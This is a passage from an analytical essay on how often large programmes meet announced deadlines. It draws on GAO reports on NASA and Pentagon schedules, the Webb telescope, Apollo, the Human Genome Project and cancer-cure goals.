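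The total rose because two projects that had finished a combined 12 months ahead of schedule left the portfolio, so their early finishes no longer offset other projects' delays. It should fall sharply next year, when three projects that account for 9.5 of the 14 years leave the count. These are the Orion crew capsule, a radar satellite built with India and an experimental supersonic aircraft, all of which have now flown. Their removal would reduce the total to about 4.5 years even if work on the remaining projects went no faster. Orion also accounts for 73% of the portfolio's cumulative cost overrun.

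The two projects that slipped by a month were years late overall when earlier delays, recorded in previous reports, are included. The supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years after its original baseline date, and the radar satellite launched more than two and a half years late.

Eight of the other 16 projects had little chance of being recorded as late. Two had only just received their first baselines, NASA had cancelled one, and it was reviewing the dates of five others, most of them connected with its Artemis Moon missions. GAO used the last dates it had for those five, although it expected some of them to slip. Excluding these eight projects, two of ten slipped.

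Two in ten is only the rate for a single year. If a fifth of projects slipped each year, independently of earlier years, a project with six years of development would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of never slipping. At GAO's rate of two in 18, the chance would be 49%.

The record is good mainly because NASA doesn't set the baseline until a review near the end of preliminary design, by which time the project team is supposed to have finished developing the technology. The official date also includes reserve time beyond what the project manager controls. Another 17 major projects had not yet reached that review, so they had no baseline and could not count as late, however long ago NASA had first announced a launch date.

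### The Pentagon's record

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the US Department of Defense's costliest programmes, reports that the department sets its baselines before design and development begin. The 43 major programmes that have put a first usable version into service took 11 years on average to do so. Another 17 are expected to take more than 12 years on average. That figure excludes six programmes that have yet to set new dates, most of them after long delays.

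GAO doubts some of the unchanged dates for entry into service. Of the 32 programmes it examined in detail, two had officially postponed entry into service by more than a year. Eight others had kept their dates but postponed tests or production decisions that have to come first.

The department also has a faster route for programmes meant to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on this route started with technology at level 6 or below, some of it at level 3 or 4. GAO found that such programmes had generally struggled to develop the technology in time. The F-15EX fighter, which started with technology at level 7 or higher, reached full production within five years. These examples agree with the NASA data, but GAO does not report what share of programmes at each level finished on time.

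An older GAO report, *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), comes closer to a base rate. GAO judged that 21% of the major programmes in the 2008 portfolio were on track to meet their original cost and schedule goals. More may have been on track to meet the schedule goals alone, but those still unfinished could have slipped later.

Some programmes never deliver. According to 2026 reports from three programmes, the department had ended them or was about to, after more than five, seven and 13 years of development. The 28 NASA programmes in the readiness study all had a final duration, so the study's averages don't show how often programmes are abandoned.

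This contrast can't isolate the effect of early baselines, because weapons and spacecraft differ in too many other ways. For example, the military often changes what it wants while a weapon is in development, as it might when an adversary improves its defences. A single project with several successive dates offers a cleaner comparison.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA began planning the James Webb Space Telescope as Hubble's successor in the 1990s and launched it on 25 December 2021. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) covers the programme up to the 2011 plan, and GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) covers most of what followed.

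| When NASA set the date | Planned launch | Delay by the actual launch | Why the date slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2005 | 2007 to 2011 | 10 to 14 years | Late decision on the rocket, limits on annual budgets |
| March 2005 | 2013 | 8 to 9 years | Too little money in reserve |
| April 2009 (first baseline) | June 2014 | 7.5 years | Budget below the probable cost, poor management and oversight |
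| 2011 | October 2018 | 3.2 years | Technical and workmanship faults found during assembly |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | 9 months | More technical problems, the Covid-19 pandemic |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | 2 months | Problems with the rocket |

The late decision to use a European rocket caused a one-year delay, and budget limits in 2006 and 2007 added another ten months. New technology was not the main cause of these early slips. In 2010 an independent panel found that the technical work was going well but that the baseline budget had never been realistic.

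Technical problems became more important after 2011. The telescope needed a first-of-its-kind folding sunshield the size of a tennis court, and the assembled observatory was too large for engineers to fully test its unfolding in a chamber that simulates space. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) reports that the 2018 plan included 5.5 months to deal with a design problem in the sunshield's cover. This fits Bitten's observation that NASA missions' costs grow most during integration and testing, when engineers first try to make all the parts work together. A project can therefore appear on schedule for years before its most difficult period begins.

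A programme can also keep an official date after its own managers expect to miss it. In October 2019, managers of the James Webb Space Telescope project put the chance of launching by March 2021 at 12%, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020). *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch* reports that NASA normally bases its schedules on a 70% chance, which would have meant July 2021. NASA still kept the March date until July 2020, and the telescope launched in December 2021, five months after the 70% date.

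### Early and late baselines

The Webb telescope's slippage depends on which launch plan it is measured from. In April 2009 NASA planned to launch in 62 months and was 90 months late, a slippage of 145%. In June 2018 it planned to launch in 33 months and was nine months late, or 27%. From the July 2020 plan, the slippage was about 13%. NASA missed all three dates, but anyone who counted slippage under 15% as roughly on time would record Webb as a success if they used the July 2020 plan.

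Early dates are less reliable partly because the design changes. The scientists who first defined STEREO, a NASA mission to observe the Sun, planned for 40 months of development and a satellite of 211 kilograms. In Bitten's figures, the final version took 70 months and weighed 612 kilograms. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) points out that critics blame estimators for underestimating such missions even though the spacecraft launched may differ greatly from the one the estimators assessed.

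Marshall and Meckling had rejected this defence half a century earlier. A funder wants to know what it will take to get a certain performance by a certain date, and if the first design cannot provide that performance, changing the design is part of the work. The same reasoning applies to a dated goal.

The right comparison for a new goal is therefore the dates that other programmes announced at a similar stage. For a goal announced while the key technology is still a laboratory component, Dubos and colleagues' average slippage of 78% at level 4 is more relevant than NASA's two slips among 18 projects in 2026. NASA set baselines for those 18 only after judging their technology and preliminary designs ready. If a programme still has to discover the principle it will use, 78% is at best a minimum for its slippage, and applies only if the programme succeeds at all.

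## The Moon landing deadline of 1961

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth "before this decade is out". NASA's Apollo programme did so in July 1969. This is one of the best-known examples of a dated goal being met. Success was also easy to judge, because the public could see whether the crew had landed and returned.

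### What engineers knew in May 1961

When Kennedy spoke, the United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, and a landing required a great deal that nobody had done. *Project Apollo*, Logsdon's history written for NASA, quotes a working group led by the engineer George Low, which had concluded in February 1961 that a landing required no invention or breakthrough.

| Problem | Position in May 1961 | Still to do |
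|---|---|---|
| Rocketry | NASA was developing the Saturn 1 rocket, with eight engines, and the F-1, a single engine as powerful as all eight | Build a rocket with five F-1 engines and upper stages that burned liquid hydrogen |
| Guidance | Missiles could steer themselves, and a Soviet probe had hit the Moon | Navigate a crew to the Moon and back |
| Rendezvous | Engineers had studied it on paper | Bring two spacecraft together in orbit |
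| Human survival | Yuri Gagarin had orbited Earth once | Keep a crew alive in space for about eight days |
| Lunar surface | Astronomers had seen it only from a distance | Find out whether it would support a lander |

Apollo was mostly an engineering problem, but the last two rows included questions that design work could not answer. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, worried in 1962 that the spacecraft had no weight to spare if crews turned out to need more protection from radiation or weightlessness. The astronomer Thomas Gold thought a lander might sink into several metres of dust. NASA could investigate these questions with short flights and robotic probes while it built the rocket, and the answers were favourable. A robotic lander touched down safely in June 1966.

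### How the date left room for delay

The forecasts that reached the White House became more ambitious after Gagarin's flight on 12 April 1961.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | First landing |
|---|---|---|
| December 1959 | NASA's long-range plan | After 1970 |
| February 1961 | Low's working group | 1968 to 1971 |
| 22 April 1961 | NASA, advising Vice President Lyndon Johnson | 1967 at the earliest |
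| 28 April 1961 | Johnson, advising Kennedy | 1966 or 1967 |
| 29 April 1961 | Wernher von Braun, head of NASA's main rocket team | 1967 or 1968 |

The fourth row comes from Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*. The April dates assumed far more money than the earlier ones, so they were not necessarily less honest estimates. But engineering may not have been the only reason for choosing 1967. *The NASA Position*, a historical account of the decision, cites evidence that American officials expected a Soviet space spectacular that year, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

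NASA's administrator, James Webb, knew how often the agency missed its target dates. He suggested that Kennedy promise a landing by the end of the decade instead of in 1967, which gave NASA two more years to deal with problems, or about 30% on top of a plan of six and a half years. That margin was not generous by the record of later NASA programmes. Of the 28 in the technology readiness study, those that started at level 5 slipped by 57% on average, and Apollo's lander had not yet been designed.

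### The decisions that held the date

NASA took 18 months to decide how to reach the Moon. Its first detailed plan for a 1967 landing, *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, relied on direct ascent, in which one giant rocket would send a complete spacecraft to the surface. NASA never built that rocket. Another option was to launch the parts on several smaller rockets and join them in Earth orbit.

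In November 1961 John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, bypassed his superiors to argue for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous. One rocket would send two joined craft into orbit round the Moon. A light lander would take astronauts down to the surface and back up to the main craft, and they would then abandon the lander and go home. Because the return capsule and its fuel stayed in orbit, the mission weighed much less, and a single Saturn V could launch it. But two spacecraft would have to meet a quarter of a million miles from Earth, and in 1961 none had yet met even near Earth.

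Von Braun's team had favoured joining the parts in Earth orbit, but in June 1962 he backed Houbolt's method, lunar orbit rendezvous, as the most likely to succeed within the decade. Wiesner objected that other methods might do more for military and later civilian uses of space. Kennedy left the choice to Webb, and NASA confirmed Houbolt's method on 7 November 1962.

By the following autumn the programme was well behind schedule. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, asked two NASA engineers who did not work directly on Apollo to review it. They reported in September 1963 that the first landing attempt would probably come in late 1971. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, found their briefing unsatisfactory and, by some accounts, asked for the material to be destroyed.

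Mueller responded with what became known as all-up testing. Von Braun's engineers were used to proving one stage of a rocket before adding the next. Mueller told them to fly every stage live, with a complete spacecraft on top, from the first launch. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, an analysis of a taped White House discussion, he cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V from six to three, and NASA flew only two. Von Braun later agreed that a landing in 1969 would have been impossible without this change.

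Apollo also had a great deal of money. NASA's budget rose by 89% in the first year after Kennedy's speech, by 101% in the second, and by a further 38% before it peaked at $5.25 billion in the 1965 financial year. This fivefold increase brought it to more than 4% of federal spending. Between 1961 and the end of 1965, NASA's staff grew from 17,500 to 34,300 and its contractors' workforce from 57,000 to 376,700.

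In 1973 NASA reported that Apollo had cost about $25 billion, more than three times the $7 billion that Low's group had estimated for a landing programme. But in April 1961 NASA had told Johnson that its whole ten-year programme would cost $33.7 billion if it aimed for a landing in 1967, so Kennedy's advisers had seen a much more realistic figure before he committed himself.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The review board found faults in design, workmanship and quality control. More than a year earlier, the programme's director, Samuel Phillips, had warned the manufacturer that he had little confidence in its future performance. After the fire, engineers fitted a hatch that opened quickly outwards, removed much of the flammable material and stopped filling the cabin with pure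 oxygen on the pad. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, 20 months later than planned.

By then the lander was the main obstacle. NASA had meant to test it with a crew in Earth orbit before the end of 1968, but it arrived at the launch site with so many faults that the flight seemed likely to slip to February or March 1969. That delay would have made a landing in 1969 unlikely. In August 1968 Low proposed sending the next crew round the Moon without a lander, so that NASA could practise flying there while engineers repaired the lander.

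Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon was a considerable risk. The Saturn V had never carried a crew, and all three stages had malfunctioned on its second test flight in April 1968. Mueller warned that a failure could endanger the programme and make the flight look like a propaganda stunt. Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 and spent 20 hours in lunar orbit. Its success allowed NASA to drop one of the remaining test missions.

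### The slips and the final margin

NASA's internal schedule of October 1962 put the earliest landing attempt in the second half of 1967. NASA reports that the date had slipped to late 1968 before the Apollo 1 fire, which delayed the programme by more than a year. But Logsdon notes that by the end of 1966, weeks before the fire, managers were already saying publicly that an attempt before the second half of 1969 would be difficult. Even without the fire, the lander could not have landed before the summer of 1969. NASA doubts that more money would have made it ready sooner, because the designers had basic technical problems to solve. The fire may therefore have delayed the landing less than it delayed the first crewed flight.

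Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and returned on 24 July, 160 days before Kennedy's deadline, with about 5% of the available time left. Without the two years that Webb had added, the deadline would have been the end of 1967, and Apollo would have missed it by almost 19 months, a slippage of 24%.

Apollo 12 launched in November 1969, so NASA could have made at least one more attempt that year if Apollo 11 had simply failed to land. But after an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, NASA did not launch another crew to the Moon for nearly ten months. The same accident and delay in July 1969 would have pushed the next attempt to May 1970, after the deadline. One of the seven missions that set out to land failed in this way, so the risk was not remote.

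### Later dates for the Moon, Mars and an asteroid

The White House has since set other dates for sending people beyond Earth orbit.

| Date set | Goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Land on the Moon and return | End of 1969 | Met in July 1969 |
| 1990 | Land on Mars | 2019 | Congress refused most of the money |
| 2004 | Return to the Moon | 2020 | President Obama cancelled the programme in 2010 |
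| 2010 | Visit an asteroid | 2025 | NASA abandoned the mission in 2017 |
| 2019 | Return to the Moon | 2024 | Missed, now planned for 2028 |

The Mars date was part of an initiative that President George H. W. Bush had announced in July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11. NASA's plans for it implied a cost of roughly $500 billion over several decades. George W. Bush's 2004 plan had a more modest aim, but a review panel found in 2009 that its budget was too small.

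In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence ordered NASA to land on the Moon within five years. NASA had been planning for 2028, and its Artemis programme is now aiming for that year again. GAO reports that Artemis II carried a crew round the Moon in April 2026, and that NASA changed the purpose of the next three missions early that year. Artemis III will now be a test in Earth orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV will make the programme's first landing, according to Vero Patriot's *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (2026).

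As of late October 2026, the target was still 2028, and *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026) describes efforts to speed up the lander. NASA has two candidates, from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and will not choose between them until tests show which is better (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). A landing at the end of 2028 would be four years late, a slippage of about 70% measured from the 2019 order.

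### Whether Apollo is a fair sample

The base rate for these five goals is one in five. Five cases from one country are too few for a precise estimate, but anyone who knew only about Apollo would put the rate far higher. This is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from cases that are known only because they succeeded. Few people remember that a president once set a date for landing on Mars.

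Secrecy can also hide failures. The Soviet leadership approved a Moon landing programme in 1964, and Soviet engineers hoped to fly cosmonauts round the Moon by October 1967. Cosmonauts made neither trip. Because the Soviet Union did not announce these plans, a list of publicly dated goals includes the American success but omits the failure of the only rival programme.

American commentators began to generalise from Apollo within days of the landing. *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) quotes a columnist who thought the same concentration of effort might bring similar success in "some useful earthly project". Logsdon allowed that the decision might have been a once-in-a-generation coincidence. But he also thought a government could repeat it when experts can establish with some confidence, before the commitment, that the goal is feasible. Kennedy could get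 a reliable answer because he was asking about engineering. Logsdon argues that a question about changing human behaviour would have received a much less precise answer.

The later Moon goals show that feasibility is not enough to ensure a landing. Apollo had already proved that people could land on the Moon, yet the 2004 programme ended without a landing and the deadline set in 2019 was missed. Money is the most obvious difference, since NASA has received about 1% of federal spending or less since the mid-1970s. The Soviet programme never had enough money either. It had capable engineers and the same rivalry to drive it, but it started three years later than Apollo and suffered from disputes between rival organisations. Apollo's success still has some value as evidence, because a forecaster can check for all of these conditions in a new programme.

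Other causes of that success were harder to foresee. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission with the Soviet Union. That November the Senate voted to cut $612 million from NASA's budget request, and White House budget staff drafted a paper on whether to back away from the landing goal. Logsdon believes that Kennedy's assassination on 22 November ended any chance of the goal being abandoned, because it turned Apollo into a memorial to him. A week earlier, a forecaster who knew that support was weakening and that NASA's own reviewers expected the first attempt in 1971 could reasonably have bet against the deadline.

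## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international programme to sequence the human genome, a full set of human DNA. DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, and sequencing it means finding their order. The human genome has about three billion bases. The project began in October 1990 with a deadline of the end of 2005, and its leaders declared it complete on 14 April 2003. Its success is harder to judge than Apollo's, because a genome sequence can be more or less complete, but people often cite both as proof that a large programme can meet an ambitious date.

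### The plan of 1990

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran the American part of the project. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (NIH and Department of Energy, 1990) budgeted about $200 million a year for roughly 15 years, or $3 billion in total. Scientists had by then sequenced just over five million bases of human DNA, less than 0.2% of the genome. Sequencing cost $2 to $5 per base, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion at that price.

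The agencies therefore decided not to sequence even one whole chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base. At 50 cents, the full sequence would take half the budget. They thought it "by no means certain" that better versions of existing methods would be cheap enough, so they also funded entirely new ones.

In the meantime, laboratories would make two kinds of map. A genetic map shows how often people inherit two DNA markers together. Markers one centimorgan apart separate in 1% of cases when a parent passes them on, and that distance averages about a million bases. A physical map measures distance in bases, using short, unique stretches of DNA as landmarks. Researchers needed the maps to find genes and work out where each sequenced piece belonged.

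### How the intermediate goals fared

The agencies set goals for the first five years and revised them in 1993. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* attributes the revision to unexpected progress. Progress on the genetic map was unexpected, but *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas, 1993) also reported several problems. Francis Collins had just taken over the NIH programme, and David Galas had led the one at the Department of Energy.

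| Goal set in 1990 | Original date | Forecast in 1993 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart | 1995 | On time | Better map (1 centimorgan) in September 1994 |
| Physical map with a landmark every 100,000 bases, or about 30,000 in all | 1995 | 1998 | 52,000 landmarks by October 1998 |
| Sequencing at 50 cents a base | 1995 | Possibly 1996 | About 50 cents at large centres in October 1998 |
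| 600 research trainees a year | 1995 | Unattainable | Dropped |
| Complete human sequence | 2005 | Too slow without more money | "Finished" sequence in April 2003 |

The physical map was up to three years, or 60%, late on a five-year plan. This is an upper limit because the map may have reached its 30,000th landmark somewhat before the October 1998 count. The cost goal may have been late too, but the 1998 figure is an average, so some centres could have reached 50 cents earlier.

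Collins and Galas wanted $100 million a year immediately for sequencing technology alone, and did not expect to finish by 2005 without it. The project had received $171 million in 1993, compared with a planned $219 million.

When the project ended, NIH's genome institute (NHGRI) announced that the project had achieved all its goals. The list in NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives the physical map's completion date without the original deadline, and it omits the trainees. The project missed some of its first intermediate dates but finished its main task early.

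### The new date and the race with Celera

In September 1998 the agencies brought the end date forward from 2005 to 2003, although the laboratories had finished only about 6% of the sequence. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) notes that the planners used the word "audacious". They justified the change by citing better technology and experience with large-scale sequencing. The year 2003 would also be the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. The planners intended to release a rough "working draft" by the end of 2001.

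Celera Genomics, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, entered the field in May 1998. The public laboratories cut the genome into large pieces, mapped each piece's position, and then broke the pieces up for sequencing. Celera proposed to break up the whole genome at once and use computers to fit the fragments together. This avoided much of the mapping, but long repeated stretches of DNA made it easy to put fragments in the wrong place.

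The public project's leaders also worried that scientists might have to pay Celera for access to the sequence. In February 1999, Collins proposed bringing the draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000 (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos 2003, *The Human Genome Project*). The centres had to increase their output about tenfold within months. Earlier attempts to more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed, and the new sequencing machines worked badly at first. But by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were reading 1,000 bases a second, compared with about 1,000 a day at the best-equipped laboratories in the mid-1980s.

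Sequencing still used the same basic method from the 1970s, which copies a piece of DNA many times, stops the copies at different bases and sorts them by length. Engineers had improved the enzymes and dyes, automated sample preparation and replaced gel slabs with thin tubes called capillaries.

Collins and Venter announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000. It is hard to say how much of the public project's acceleration was due to Celera. Scientists at the largest public centres had been asking for a faster pace since the mid-1990s, and the agencies had begun work on their 1998 plan before Celera appeared. The evidence that Celera influenced the draft is stronger, because less than a year after the company's launch the centres accepted a schedule they thought risky. However, this account comes from the leaders of the public project, who had reason to play down a rival's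 part in their success.

### Three dates for a complete genome

| Version | Coverage | Gaps | Compared with the end of 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2000 | 90% of the part containing genes | About 150,000 | 5.5 years early |
| "Finished" sequence, April 2003 | 99% of the part containing genes | Fewer than 400 | 2.7 years early |
| Gapless sequence, March 2022 | One whole genome, without a Y chromosome | None | 16 years late |

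The draft was useful for finding genes, but a typical base lay in an unbroken stretch of 81,900 bases, compared with 27 million in the 2003 version. Collins later admitted that he had felt some embarrassment at the White House ceremony because much of the analysis remained to be done. Nine months after the drafts appeared in print, Maher's *A Flood in Genomics* reported that the public laboratories had finished 55% of the genome and had another 42% in draft.

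NHGRI called the sequence "finished" if it had fewer than one error per 10,000 bases and gaps only where existing technology could not reliably read the DNA. The missing DNA was mostly repetitive and made up about 8% of the whole genome, compared with 1% of the part containing genes. The international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium filled in the rest in 2022 with machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA. A complete Y chromosome followed in 2023.

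The 1990 plan called for the complete sequence of human DNA. Taken literally, that goal was met 16 years late, a slippage of 107%. But in October 1998, more than four years before they declared success, the agencies wrote that gaps nobody could close were acceptable if the laboratories recorded their size and position. The fairest completion date is therefore 2003. A scorer should not rely on the test in NHGRI's final list of goals, 95% of the part containing genes, because it was easier than the one set in 1998.

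The project also came in under budget, at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. That figure covers only spending by NIH and the Department of Energy, which in 1998 expected to produce 60 to 70% of the sequence. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand note in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* that the total depends on which activities are counted and that the foreign contribution is hard to estimate.

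### The $1,000 genome

In Global Agenda (2003), Collins named sequencing a person's genome for $1,000 or less as one of his institute's most audacious goals for the next decade. Sequencing a genome then cost $10 million to $50 million. In early 2004 NIH invited proposals to cut that cost at least a hundredfold within about five years. In a parallel call, NIH allowed "as much as ten years" to reach $1,000. That October NHGRI funded 11 teams to work towards a $100,000 genome and seven to work towards a $1,000 genome.

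Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that the average cost of sequencing a genome at NHGRI-funded laboratories fell from $108,065 in July 2009 to $70,333 that October, so the first target was met about five years after the first grants. The second is harder to date. Illumina (2014), which makes sequencing machines, announced the first $1,000 genome in January 2014, and NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* gives 2014 as the year the programme culminated. But the average cost at NHGRI-funded laboratories was still $4,008 in January 2014 and did not fall below $1,000 until February 2019.

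Bio-IT World's *What You Need to Know About Illumina's New Sequencers* (2014) reports that Illumina's figure included not only the price of the chemicals but also $135 for wear on the machines and $65 for labour and sample preparation. But the figure assumed that a laboratory would keep the machines busy, and the system could sequence tens of thousands of genomes a year. Since NIH had asked for technology capable of a $1,000 genome, 2014 is a reasonable date for success. If the goal is instead taken to be ordinary research projects paying $1,000, the date is 2019, which was five years late.

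These cheap genomes were also incomplete. Illumina's machines read 150 bases from each end of a fragment, and laboratories aligned these reads to the existing human sequence, which left significant gaps.

The cost of sequencing a genome was at first falling too slowly to reach the $1,000 target. Between September 2001 and October 2007, the average cost fell by about 35% a year, to $7.1 million. At that rate, a genome would have cost about $500,000 in January 2014. Laboratories instead adopted machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell to $342,502 within a year. NIH had warned that the $1,000 goal needed substantial fundamental research, which made success harder to forecast than it had been for the original sequence. But researchers already had several promising approaches in 2004, and only one had to work for the goal to be met.

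### The medical predictions

At the White House in June 2000, President Clinton predicted that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases, but he gave no date. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) reproduced six predictions he had made for 2010 and concluded that all had come true, "with some caveats".

An outsider can easily check one of the six predictions, a US ban on genetic discrimination, which became law in May 2008. Others are too vague to score. Collins had predicted that many primary-care providers would "begin to practise genetic medicine", which could be interpreted in many ways. He had also predicted that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, which could come true without any progress. In the same article he conceded that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

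*Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010) lists further predictions for 2020 and 2030. In 2021 the biotechnology magazine GEN asked specialists to assess Collins's forecasts.

| Prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests that predict a dozen conditions | 2010 | Met, in Collins's own judgement |
| Successful gene therapy for a few conditions | 2010 | Late: GEN counted two US approvals, in 2017 and 2019 |
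| Genetic tests to guide prescriptions as standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | Missed: such testing was still relatively rare in 2021 |
| A genome sequenced for less than $1,000 | 2030 | Met by 2019 at the latest |
| An average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | Very unlikely: US life expectancy was still below 80 in the mid-2020s |

GEN considered the predictions fairly accurate overall, and the one about matching cancer treatment to each tumour's genes came partly true. But Collins was too optimistic about gene therapy and prescribing and at least 11 years too pessimistic about the cost of sequencing, so general optimism cannot explain both errors. He seems to have underestimated how fast a measurable technology would improve and overestimated how quickly its results would change medicine.

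Collins had also suggested in 2000 that a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, a critique published as 2020 approached, argues that this had not happened. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, the same critics trace the failure to the expectation that differences in DNA would be closely linked to common diseases. By Collins's own account, surveys of the whole genome had explained only a small fraction of the inherited risk of common diseases by 2010, so genetic tests could predict little about who would get them.

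### Why the sequencing date was easier to forecast

In October 1998, the share of the genome already sequenced was a poor guide to the finishing date, and the cost of sequencing was a better one. The laboratories had finished 6% of the genome in eight years, and at their rate at the time, 90 million bases a year, the rest would have taken another 31 years. But the cost per base had fallen from between $2 and $5 in 1990 to about 50 cents, and it reached nine cents in November 2002. Over the whole period, it fell by an average of 22 to 27% a year.

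A forecaster in 1998 could therefore estimate the cost of sequencing the remaining 2.8 billion bases. At 50 cents a base, the total was $1.4 billion, or $280 million a year for five years. The planned price of 25 cents would halve that to $140 million a year, well within the $200 million a year that the agencies had originally requested, and foreign partners would pay for part of the work. Twenty centres could divide the work. Researchers had already used the method to complete the genomes of yeast in 1996 and the bacterium *E. coli* in 1997.

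Nobody could make a similar calculation for the medical predictions. Researchers did not know how many genes affected diabetes or heart disease, or whether finding those genes would lead to a treatment. The number of known disease genes rose from fewer than 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003, but nobody knew how many would be needed to transform medicine.

The original 2005 deadline was much less secure than the 2003 deadline set in 1998, which forecasters had good reason to trust when the agencies announced it. The 2005 date depended on cheaper sequencing. In 1990 the cost per base had to fall by at least three-quarters before large-scale sequencing could begin, and the agencies did not know whether existing methods could achieve that.

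## Dated promises to cure cancer and other diseases

The campaign for the US National Cancer Act of 1971, which began the "War on Cancer", took Apollo as its model. In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, the philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies placed a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* (Rettig, 1977, *Cancer Crusade*). The lobbyist Luke Quinn, who wrote it, told President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer, and quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber's view that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. Quinn suggested conquering cancer by America's 200th birthday, in 1976. An undated campaign memo, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, proposed the same year, although it conceded that drugs could successfully treat only four or five minor forms of the disease.

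Congress soon adopted the date. At Quinn's request, Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution calling the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976", and both houses passed it unanimously in the summer of 1970. Senator Ralph Yarborough asked a panel of consultants what it would take to cure the major forms of cancer by then. Rettig notes that nobody called the date preposterous in Congress, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research.

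In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) cited the splitting of the atom and the Moon landing but gave no date for a cure, and warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". The law he signed that December, *The National Cancer Act of 1971* (U.S. Congress, 1971), also set no date. It required annual progress reports and five-year plans, and authorised research budgets rising from $400 million to $600 million over three years. The 1976 goal therefore came from lobbyists and from a resolution with no legal force.

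### The scientific objection

Many scientists wanted the money but rejected the comparison with Apollo. A February 1971 resolution by the Association of American Medical Colleges (reproduced in AAMC, 1971) pointed out that nobody yet knew the basic nature and origins of cancer. Nuclear energy and spaceflight had rested on scientific theory, but there was no equivalent theory for cancer. Cook, who writes a blog on mathematics, quotes the cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman as saying that an all-out effort would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The campaign memo had listed Spiegelman as a possible member of its commission.

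At a Senate hearing in March 1971, Claiborne Pell asked whether cancer would already be conquered if the country had spent as much on it over ten years as on the Moon. Robert Marston, the director of NIH, said absolutely not, because officials would have put the money into the wrong areas. Apollo's managers could speed up the work by spending more because they knew what to build, whereas a cancer programme in 1961 would have had to guess which research to fund.

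Supporters of a crash programme thought bureaucracy was the main obstacle. Senator Jacob Javits argued that a concentrated project could break through sooner than the existing agencies. But even Benno Schmidt, who had chaired Yarborough's panel, later recalled that scientists had needed basic research to understand diseases such as cancer before they could hope to cure them. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* contrasts his account with the campaign's public rhetoric.

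The bicentennial passed without a general cure. Bailar (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, calculated that the US cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970. Some patients did benefit. By about 1980, 74% of people with Hodgkin's disease survived for five years, compared with 40% in 1960.

### Later goals for cancer

The later goals are easier to score because most concern the death rate. The table mainly uses the age-adjusted rates in the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2016*.

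| Set by | Deadline | Promised cut in the death rate | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI, by 1985 | 2000 | 50% from the projected rate | About 12% |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | 2015 | 50% from 1990 | 26% |
| Federal health department, 2000 | 2010 | 21% from 1999 | 14% |
| NCI, 2003 | 2015 | 100% (an end to death from cancer) | 17% |
| White House, 2022 | 2047 | 50% from 2022 | Not yet due |

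NCI's goal for 2000 was to cut cancer mortality to 50% below the rate it projected for that year. *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, an article in the cancer policy newsletter The Cancer Letter, prints the plan's wording. People often describe the goal as halving cancer mortality, but the projected rate was higher than the rate at the time because lung cancer was still increasing. Between 1985 and 2000, the rate fell by 6%, from 211.4 to 198.8 deaths per 100,000 people. If it had kept rising as it did between 1980 and 1985, it would have reached about 225, so the actual rate was about 12% below that trend.

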